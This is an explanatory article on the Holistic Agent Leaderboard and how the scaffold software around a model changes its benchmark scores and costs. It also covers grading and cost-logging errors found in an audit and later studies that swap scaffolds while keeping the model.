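# The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the effect of agent scaffolds on model scores

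## How an AI agent gets a benchmark score, and what HAL was built to compare

Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 42% on a set of tasks inside one piece of software, called a scaffold, and 78% on the same tasks inside another. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, reported both scores in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The post comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) project, a public ranking of AI agents that Kapoor runs with Arvind Narayanan and colleagues.

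A language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets the model act over many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. A typical scaffold works in a loop. It sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with, for example, a shell command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the agent reaches a limit.

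A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the answers. Researchers test an agent on it with an evaluation harness, which starts the agent on each task, logs what it does and passes the result to a grader. The grader is code that checks whether the attempt succeeded. An attempt at one task is called a rollout, and a pass through all the tasks is called a run. The score is the share of tasks the agent solved.

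Many writers use "harness" to mean the scaffold, but Kapoor and colleagues use it for their evaluation software, which stays the same whichever scaffold they test. Here, "scaffold" means the software around the model, and "evaluation harness" means the software that runs the test.

### One task from start to finish

The tasks in the opening example come from CORE-Bench Hard. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, all with code and data on CodeOcean, a site for sharing runnable research code. The agent must reproduce a paper's results. HAL uses the hardest of the three difficulty levels and the 45 papers that Siegel and colleagues set aside for testing.

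The evaluation harness starts a fresh virtual machine and copies the agent's code and the paper's repository onto it. The repository contains the paper's code, its data and a README file with instructions. At the Hard level it lacks the Dockerfile, a file that a computer could use to rebuild the right software environment automatically. The prompt contains between one and eight questions about results such as a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10 or the correlation between two variables in a named plot of indoor air quality.

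The agent has to read the README, work out which libraries the code needs, install compatible versions, then find the right command and run it. If the code runs, the agent looks for the answers in the output, which may be a line in the terminal, a table in a PDF or a figure. It writes them to report.json under the labels specified in the prompt. The evaluation harness copies this file off the machine, deletes the machine and grades the answers.

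Siegel and colleagues had reproduced every paper three times by hand. The grader accepts an answer if it falls inside a 95% prediction interval from those three runs, which allows for randomness in the code's output. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary. The agent gets credit for the task only if every answer is right, so an agent that gets the code to run but misreads one axis label scores zero, the same as an agent that never got started.

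### Where the scaffold comes in

Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds on these tasks: AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose scaffold, and CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT they adapted to the benchmark over a few days. Their list of changes is a good guide to what a scaffold does.

Some of the changes were instructions. AutoGPT agents tended to install libraries piecemeal, in response to each crash. The CORE-Agent prompt for the Hard level therefore includes instructions to work out all the dependencies and install them before running any code. It also includes instructions to list the whole results folder and pick the five most relevant files for each question before examining any image.

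Siegel and colleagues also gave both scaffolds a tool that sends an image and a question to a vision model, so that the agent could read plots. They found faults in AutoGPT's existing tools. Its shell tool could not chain two commands, which they fixed. Another tool ran Python without the libraries the agent had just installed, so they added a line to the prompt forbidding its use. A model that picked the wrong tool could fail a task for reasons largely unrelated to its understanding of the science.

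The scaffold also controls the model's context, which is the text the model receives at each step. Installing software can print thousands of lines. When a tool's output was too long, AutoGPT returned an error and the model received none of the output. Siegel and colleagues changed AutoGPT to cut only the middle of long outputs, so the model received the beginning and end. Scaffolds can also shorten the record of earlier steps, as AutoGPT does by automatically summarising past actions.

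Scaffolds can also include checks and retries. AutoGPT agents sometimes finished without writing report.json, or wrote it with the wrong labels, so CORE-Agent includes a small program that checks for both errors. Retries help because AI companies limit how many requests a customer can send. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent that neither retries a refused request nor reports the error can fail silently, in which case the evaluation counts an infrastructure fault as a wrong answer.

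Finally, each run needs a stopping rule. Siegel and colleagues ended a run once its model fees exceeded $4 and limited each task to two hours. The UK government's *core bench*, another implementation of the same benchmark, has a default limit of 30 messages. HAL's general-purpose scaffold allows 200 steps. An agent still resolving a version conflict after 30 messages fails under the UK default but might well succeed with HAL's 200 steps. Some of these limits are set in the scaffold and others in the evaluation harness, but the score depends on both.

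HAL uses a later build of CORE-Agent, which may differ in its details from the 2024 version. The team wrote it with smolagents, a library from the company Hugging Face that made it easy to swap models.

### Why HAL was built

A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold and the rules of the test. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), researchers argued that agent evaluations also had to control for cost. An agent can call its model many times, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone encourages people to build extremely expensive agents to reach the top. The researchers proposed plotting accuracy against cost. They also tried to reproduce published results on two benchmarks, WebArena and HumanEval, found pervasive problems, and concluded that the field lacked standard practice.

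HAL took up both demands and added a third concern, that hardly anyone had compared models under the same scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues went through earlier evaluations of the models and benchmarks they planned to use. Only 2 of the 9 benchmarks had ever had one scaffold run with four or more of the models on their list. (For two of the other benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench, HAL is itself the official leaderboard, so the gap in outside work concerns the remaining seven.)

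The collected entries for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, include scores from different scaffolds. The score for Claude Opus 4.1 came from a scaffold with a shell tool and a file-editing tool. DeepSeek R1 had run in a scaffold called Agentless, and one of the GPT-4.1 scores came from a "custom setup". SWE-bench was among the better benchmarks for comparison because four of the listed models had been run in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open scaffold. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, dozens of teams had submitted results for GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly using their own scaffolds. Readers therefore had little basis for judging which model was better, and this is the root of the later argument about scores that AI companies publish.

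Part of the reason was the work involved. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and running its tasks one at a time could take weeks more. Scaffolds often contained code that worked with only one company's models. Companies also use different formats for the same setting, such as how long a model should reason before it answers.

HAL addresses this with a common interface. A scaffold has to provide only one function, which accepts tasks and returns answers, and a benchmark has to provide its tasks and grader. The evaluation harness starts hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, translates requests for the different model companies, and logs every call and its cost. Because the scaffold and the benchmark don't depend on each other's internal workings, researchers can change the scaffold while keeping the model, tasks and grader the same.

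The separation is less clean in practice. Kapoor and colleagues note that the task descriptions in AssistantBench, a benchmark of web errands, include an instruction not to guess, which they think belongs in the scaffold. HAL's general-purpose scaffold gets a few additions for each benchmark, such as the required answer format. Even holding the model constant takes care. Together AI, which hosts open models, moved its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the name, so runs from before and after the switch appear to test the same model when they actually test different versions.

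### What HAL ran

The team selected 9 benchmarks from a survey of 30 and ran 9 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 21,730 rollouts at a cost of about $40,000. The paper came out in October 2025, and its final version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences and several Princeton bodies. OpenAI and Google, whose models HAL ranks, also provided free use of their models, according to Princeton University's *HAL* site. The site now lists 26,597 rollouts. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so HAL mostly covers models from 2025.

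Five of the benchmarks matter most for the question of scaffolds.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks in HAL | Scaffolds in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces a paper's results from its code and data | 45 | CORE-Agent, HAL Generalist Agent |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes real problems that users reported in software projects on GitHub | 50 | SWE-Agent, HAL Generalist Agent |
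| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | SeeAct, Browser-Use |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles an airline customer's requests, such as changing a flight | 50 | HAL Generalist Agent |
| GAIA | Answers questions that take web search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research |

The HAL Generalist Agent is the team's own scaffold for use across benchmarks. It has a web search tool, a browser, a Python interpreter, a shell, a file editor and a tool for answering questions about images, and it has the model revise its plan every four steps. The other scaffolds are more specialised. SWE-Agent gives the model a custom set of commands for editing code. SeeAct works from screenshots of web pages, while Browser-Use controls a browser through the Playwright automation library. Open Deep Research, from Hugging Face, is a scaffold for searching the web and reasoning about the results.

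Only the first three benchmarks in the table had two scaffolds in the main analysis, so only they can be used to compare scaffolds while keeping the model the same. TAU-bench Airline was meant to be a fourth. The team spent about $1,000 running a second scaffold on it, from the benchmark's official repository, but threw out the results after finding that the examples in the scaffold's prompt included test tasks. GAIA has a second scaffold in the paper's appendix, the HAL Generalist Agent, but the team could not run it with every model and left it out of the main analysis. The appendix has similar partial results for some of the other benchmarks.

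The main analysis covers 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, counting a model twice if it was run at two levels of reasoning effort. These combinations include only 34 matched pairs that can be used to compare scaffolds, with 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 10 on Online Mind2Web. The two scaffolds in a pair differ in prompts, tools, context handling and stopping rules all at once, so a difference in score can show that the scaffold mattered but not which part was responsible.

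Most of these combinations were also run only once. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to cost, since some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on a selection of HAL's benchmarks. Repeating the whole HAL study five times would have cost about $200,000. On Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, 47 of the 49 entries are based on one run.

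This matters because language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. With 45 tasks, each one is worth 2.2 percentage points. If rollouts are independent, the score of an agent that averages around 40% on CORE-Bench Hard will have a standard deviation of at most about 7 points across runs, and the difference between two such runs will have a standard deviation of at most about 10. The true figures are probably smaller, since an agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never. A gap of 36 points is well beyond this variation, but a gap of five points between two scaffolds, each run once, could easily be due to chance.

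## HAL's results for the same model under two scaffolds

Most of the HAL paper's evidence about scaffolds comes from CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini. On each benchmark Kapoor and colleagues tested 12 model configurations: nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration ran in a scaffold written for the benchmark and in the HAL Generalist Agent. The task-specific scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24. The scores, in percent, were:

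| Model (reasoning effort) | CORE-Bench: CORE-Agent | CORE-Bench: generalist | SWE-bench: SWE-Agent | SWE-bench: generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 36 | 54 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high) | 42 | 33 | 54 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36 | 31 | 50 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 24 | 38 | 54 | 24 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 27 | 11 | 46 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 22 | 44 | 2 |
| o3 (medium) | 24 | 22 | 46 | 0 |
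| o4-mini (low) | 18 | 16 | 54 | 6 |
| o4-mini (high) | 27 | 36 | 50 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18 | 9 | 24 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 4 | 24 | 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist scaffolds lose substantial accuracy in exchange for working across benchmarks. This conclusion fits the SWE-bench results much better than the CORE-Bench results. SWE-Agent's average lead over the generalist scaffold is 27 points, while CORE-Agent's is 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort solved six more CORE-Bench tasks with the generalist scaffold than with CORE-Agent.

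OpenAI's models account for much of SWE-Agent's lead on SWE-bench. They scored 34 to 48 points lower in the generalist scaffold than in SWE-Agent, while Anthropic's scored 8 to 30 points lower. o3 solved none of the 50 tasks in the generalist scaffold, at a cost of $586, and 23 in SWE-Agent, at a cost of $483. OpenAI's models could use the generalist scaffold well elsewhere. On CORE-Bench, o4-mini at high effort scored 36% in it, better than in CORE-Agent. Something specific to this combination of models, scaffold and benchmark seems to have gone wrong, but the scores alone don't show what.

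Other researchers have cited the SWE-bench gaps more than the CORE-Bench ones. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that switching from SWE-Agent to the generalist scaffold lowers GPT-5's score from 46% to 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 68% to 34%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page has the same scores, but Sonnet 4.5 joined the leaderboard too late to be in the HAL paper's counts. Zhang and colleagues also say these gaps are much larger than the differences between models in either scaffold. For the three models they name, that is true in SWE-Agent, where scores span about 22 points. In the generalist scaffold, the same models span about 30 points, which is close to the 34-point gaps for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. Across HAL's whole table, SWE-Agent scores range from 0% to 72%, a wider spread than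 any of the three gaps.

### How much of a gap could be chance

If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). This is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the agent's long-run average on tasks of that kind. For GPT-5 on the 50 SWE-bench tasks:

- SWE-Agent: √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 points
- Generalist: √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points
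- Difference between them: √(0.070² + 0.046²) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

The 34-point gap is about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it. The calculation treats the two runs as independent even though they used the same tasks. A task that is hard with one scaffold is usually hard with the other, so the true standard error is probably a little smaller.

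On CORE-Bench, none of the 12 gaps between scaffolds reaches two standard errors. GPT-5 comes closest, with 12 tasks solved under one scaffold and 5 under the other, a gap of 15.6 points with a standard error of 8.1. CORE-Agent won nine of the 12 comparisons. If the scaffolds were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, it would win nine or more about 7% of the time. The corresponding figure for SWE-Agent's 11 wins is 0.3%. Both percentages are somewhat too low, because three of the models appear twice and their results aren't independent.

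One run per scaffold gives only a rough idea of how big a gap in scores is, even when chance can't explain it. HAL ran Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent twice and got 54% and 68%. The paper reports the 54% run, which puts SWE-Agent 12 points ahead of the generalist scaffold. With the other run, the lead would have been 26 points.

The formula also accounts only for random variation. If a fault in a scaffold stops its answers from reaching the grader, a second run will have the same fault, and the low score will look precise.

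### The ninefold difference in cost

Kapoor and colleagues show that scaffolds affect cost with an example from Online Mind2Web, the benchmark of tasks on live websites. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5, which cost $171. Their accuracy differed by only two points.

The example changes the model and the scaffold together, so it can't isolate the effect of the scaffold. HAL's pages for *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* supply the two missing combinations:

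| | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

With GPT-5, Browser-Use cost 4.3 times as much as SeeAct, and with Sonnet 4 it cost 6.4 times as much. Switching from GPT-5 to Sonnet 4 multiplied the cost by 1.4 in SeeAct and 2.1 in Browser-Use. Going by the listed prices, the scaffold accounts for most of the ninefold difference, although the paper's example doesn't establish this.

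Which scaffold gives higher accuracy depends on the model. All four Claude configurations did better with Browser-Use, by 3 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5, o3 and both settings of o4-mini did better with SeeAct, by 10 to 13 points. GPT-4.1, which scored 36% with Browser-Use and 30% with SeeAct, is an exception to Kapoor and colleagues' summary that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. It is also the only one of these OpenAI models that isn't a reasoning model, so the company may not be what determines which scaffold works better.

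Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks, which brings the standard error of a difference down to about 4 points. Sonnet 4 scored 3 points higher with Browser-Use, which could easily be chance, but the gaps of 10 points or more probably aren't. Gaps that large can change a ranking, as when GPT-5 scores 14 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SeeAct but 6 points below it in Browser-Use. The 6-point deficit alone might be noise, but the 20-point swing probably isn't. However, the websites are live, so the tasks may have differed slightly between runs on different dates.

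### A reanalysis of the leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, collected HAL's public scores and costs for 18 models and asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation. They converted each score p to its logit, log(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain can represent a larger improvement. They then fitted a regression of this form:

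logit(score) = benchmark effect + b × log(cost)

This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so the benchmark and the cost together explained about half of the variation. They then fitted the regression twice more, once adding an effect for each model and once adding an effect for each scaffold. The scaffold effects improved the fit more than the model effects did. Adding both, in either order, gave similar results.

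The comparison probably overstates the effect of scaffolds relative to models. Most of the scaffolds in the data ran on a single benchmark, so the estimated gap between specialist and generalist scaffolds can differ for each benchmark. Each model gets only one effect across all benchmarks, even if it is good at coding and poor at web browsing. Kapoor and colleagues found that models do vary in this way, with an average rank correlation of only 0.46 between their scores on different benchmarks. Controlling for cost may also remove some of the difference between models, since stronger models often cost more per token.

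Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparisons mostly use HAL's generalist scaffold as the baseline, and that a weaker baseline with no tools would have made many of the other scaffolds look far better. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis behind the plots under their guidance. The result is best read as a description of HAL's particular scaffolds, not as an estimate of how much scaffolds matter in general.

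They also used Kendall's tau to measure how well the ranking of models under one scaffold predicts their ranking under another. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If no models tie, a pair keeps its order with probability (1 + tau)/2. On GAIA, the benchmark of research questions, tau between the generalist scaffold and Open Deep Research was 0.17, so about 58% of model pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

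GAIA is a striking but atypical case. The appendix to the reanalysis describes most rankings as moderately well preserved, although the main text reports substantial reordering on most benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold helped every model. Noise lowers tau too, since models with similar scores swap places between runs even with the same scaffold.

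The GAIA results also suggest that a generalist scaffold does not always lower accuracy. The three best GAIA results on Princeton University's site all come from the generalist scaffold, and the highest is 74.5%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The rollouts that never reached the grader

HAL discarded one of its two scaffolds for TAU-bench Airline, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, because the scaffold's prompt contained test tasks. According to the *TAU-bench Airline* page, HAL had replaced it with a scaffold called Tool Calling by December 2025. The new results seemed to confirm the pattern from SWE-bench. The model o3 scored 54% with Tool Calling and 20% with the generalist scaffold, a gap of 34 points, or nearly four standard errors.

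Much of that gap came from a grading fault. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) recomputed parts of HAL's results from its published logs. The audit concentrated on the 41 of 50 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. On these tasks, the generalist scaffold trailed by 13 points across the nine models that HAL had run in both scaffolds.

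TAU-bench grades a rollout only when the conversation formally ends. The agent can end it by calling certain tools, such as a transfer to a human agent, or the simulated customer can end it by replying with a stop signal. The generalist scaffold typically finished its work, sent the customer one closing message and quit. Unless it had already transferred the customer, the stop signal usually didn't come, so the grader didn't run and HAL's software stored the rollout as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool Calling rollouts but only 51% of the generalist ones.

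Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and graded the results with the benchmark's own rule. The generalist's pooled accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, matching that of Tool Calling, whose score barely changed.

Most of the generalist's gain came from airline tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by leaving the database alone. The comparison is fair because the benchmark applies the same lenient rule to Tool Calling. On tasks that do require a change, the generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing rollouts on those tasks contained the required change, so the agents had done the work but received no credit for it.

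The two scaffolds tie when scores are averaged over models. The generalist scaffold trailed for eight of the nine models before re-grading and for seven afterward, mostly by a few points. With o3, its deficit on the 41 tasks shrank from 29 points to 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 10 points higher in the generalist scaffold, which offsets the other models' deficits in the average. Each model had between 40 and 82 generalist rollouts, so the small remaining gaps could be due to chance.

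### Costs counted twice

The audit also found an error in HAL's listed costs. When an agent calls a model through a library, HAL's logging software can record both the agent's call to the library and the library's call to the model company. Both records have the same token count, and HAL added the two counts. Of the 134 runs whose logs Liu checked, 70 had exactly double the true token count and 46 had the correct one. For example, the Tool Calling run with Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99.

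Liu's cost check didn't include Online Mind2Web, but HAL's page for the benchmark now has a warning that some of its costs are exactly twice what they should be. The ninefold cost gap between Browser-Use with Sonnet 4 and SeeAct with GPT-5 is therefore uncertain. If the error affects only the Browser-Use run, its true cost is about $789 and the gap is 4.6-fold. If it affects only the SeeAct run, the gap is 18-fold. Even if HAL doubled only Browser-Use's costs, Browser-Use was still more expensive than SeeAct with the same model, costing 2.2 times as much with GPT-5 and 3.2 times as much with Sonnet 4.

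The paper's finding that the generalist was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons is less reliable. The generalist was cheaper in all 12 CORE-Bench comparisons, but in 10 of them CORE-Agent cost less than twice as much, so a mistakenly doubled cost on one side could reverse the order. The two scaffolds use the same underlying library, though, so the error may well affect both alike. In the eight SWE-bench comparisons where the generalist was cheaper, SWE-Agent cost nearly three to nearly eight times as much, so doubling alone can't reverse the order. However, SWE-Agent also reuses text that the model company has already processed, which is cheaper, and Kapoor and colleagues calculated its cost at the full price.

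A third error affects HAL's logs but not its scores. To grade an airline task, the software carries out the reference solution, and it saved those actions in the same list as the agent's own. Liu found the reference actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools but appeared to have carried out the complete solution.

### HAL's reply and what the audit left alone

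Liu reported the three errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's team reproduced all of them from its own archive, confirmed this on October 7, and added notices to the leaderboard dated October 5. The airline page now describes the generalist scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with the Tool Calling scores. HAL has not yet recalculated the costs, and the archived results are unchanged. Liu published corrected figures in November because the September report had used a simpler test for whether the grader had run, which missed 73 generalist rollouts that the grader had scored.

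None of this changes the counts of 9 of 12 and 11 of 12, which don't include TAU-bench. The audit didn't re-grade any CORE-Bench or SWE-bench rollouts, and it used the SWE-bench logs only to check costs. The airline fault also depends on a simulated customer, which CORE-Bench and SWE-bench don't have. On CORE-Bench, the evaluation harness collects and grades the agent's answer file regardless of how the agent stopped.

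A different fault could still explain some of the SWE-bench gaps. The near-zero scores of OpenAI's models in the generalist scaffold are the ones to check first. HAL has published the logs, so anyone could see whether those agents failed to fix the software or fixed it and got no credit.

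## Experiments that swap the scaffold and keep the model

In early December 2025, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench Hard in a different scaffold. The model had solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42%) in HAL's own run, which used CORE-Agent, and 35 (78%) in Carlini's, which used Anthropic's programming scaffold, Claude Code. The team spent three days checking the result and confirmed it.

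The HAL team then declared the benchmark solved with a score of 95%, but the last 17 points came from corrected grading. As Kapoor explained in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the grader had penalised small rounding differences on questions where the team's three manual runs gave identical numbers. Some other questions had more than one valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, accepted them on eight affected tasks and dropped another task because its dataset was no longer online, which left two failures in 44 tasks.

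Claude Code was therefore not responsible for the whole rise from 42% to 95%, contrary to some accounts. The two scores were also graded differently, since Princeton University's leaderboard shows a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run. The same corrections might have raised CORE-Agent's 42% too.

Carlini also ran three other Claude models in Claude Code. HAL's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these scores, in percent:

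| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent (high reasoning effort) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 | 42 |

The score pairs Kapoor quoted mix reasoning settings. For the two Sonnet models he used CORE-Agent's high-effort scores, while the Claude Code runs have no effort label. Against the unlabelled CORE-Agent runs, Claude Code's lead grows from 13 to 18 points for Sonnet 4 and from 18 to 24 for Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.1 he used CORE-Agent's unlabelled run, which is 9 points ahead of Claude Code, but its high-effort run ties with Claude Code. That 9-point gap is only four tasks, less than one standard error, so the apparent reversal may be chance. The choice of setting makes no difference for Opus 4.5.

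Kapoor was unsure what caused the jump and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's low-level instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

The HAL Generalist Agent has few instructions specific to CORE-Bench, yet Opus 4.5 scored only 33% with it, according to HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Removing the instructions is evidently not enough to produce a high score. But both of HAL's scaffolds use the smolagents library, so a weakness there could have lowered the model's score in either. Running Opus 4.5 in a simple scaffold built without smolagents would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the library, but the leaderboard has no such run.

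The episode changed the HAL team's plans. The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, so it could compare many models in one scaffold. Kapoor wrote that this assumption might no longer hold and that the team was considering scaffolds suited to particular models. Little of this reached the leaderboard before Kapoor and colleagues paused adding new models to work on reliability. Claude Code still appears with only four models on one benchmark, and Liu reports that HAL's code repository was archived in July 2026. Other researchers have studied how closely models and scaffolds are coupled.

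### Rankings that change with the scaffold

If models and scaffolds are tightly coupled, the better of two models in one scaffold may be the worse in another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested this with 66 configurations. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The clearest reversal came on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, where the scores in percent were:

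| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57 | 49 |
| openJiuwen | 41 | 54 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35 | 52 |
| PI | 30 | 60 |
| The vendor's own | 49 | 56 |

Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands amounts to five tasks and could easily be chance. Its 30-point deficit in PI is about three and a half standard errors. The 38-point swing between the two scaffolds is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference even though these are the most extreme results among many comparisons. Someone who tested the two models only in PI would think much less of Claude than someone who used OpenHands.

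*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers more scaffolds and finds smaller gaps for most models. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, once each, and gave partial credit for finished parts of a task. For nine of the models, the average scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose.

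Part of these gaps comes from one weak scaffold, Nanobot, which had the lowest score with six of the ten models. Without it, the gap for each of the three GPT-5.6 models shrinks to about 3 points. Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves results. They picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks, then measured the benefit on the rest. Compared with using one good scaffold for all the models, matching changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points.

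Stronger models were less sensitive to the scaffold by one measure. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across scaffolds was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. But the share of tasks with full credit still differed between scaffolds by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model overall, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3. A capable model may complete most of a task in any scaffold but miss the last requirement in some. Li and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench also suggest that scaffolds can affect strong models.

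Two benchmarks from November 2026 found gaps of similar size. In *OfficePrism* (2026), the best and worst of five scaffolds differed by a median of 8.6 points for the same model, and by 15.4 at most. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tested eleven models in five scaffolds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8 points below its average in Claude Code. In another scaffold, OpenClaw, each model scored close to its average.

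### Swaps that barely change success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no advantage in pairing Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, the combination that had done so well on CORE-Bench. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 it compared this pairing with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest.

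To account for chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second favors Triframe. METR worried that it had given Claude Code too few tokens, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

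*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, then tested both models in deepagents, a neutral scaffold. The tasks were private to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted the same 80 tasks twice. Compared with deepagents, the vendor's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower with Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). Both intervals include differences of several points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show which scaffold is better or that they are equal.

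*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how much a score changes when the same scaffold is run again, which none of the comparisons above did. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell, and repeated runs of every model without changing anything. Yangze Liu also wrote the audit of HAL, so the two studies don't come from independent critics.

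Their main measure was the share of tasks that flip, meaning the agent solves the task in one run and fails it in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also flipped 13%, and swapping the model flipped 26%. Most flips cancel out in the total score, so two runs can score nearly the same while solving somewhat different tasks.

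With a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could bound the score differences between scaffolds. They compared three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models, and eight of the twelve differences had 90% intervals within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The exceptions went in opposite directions, and an average over models would hide them. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard set, in two runs of each, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

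Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, compared the effects of models and scaffolds on a much larger scale. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in a shared scaffold, Terminus-2, and in its vendor's scaffold, with three attempts per task. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated that the effects of the models spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for scaffolds.

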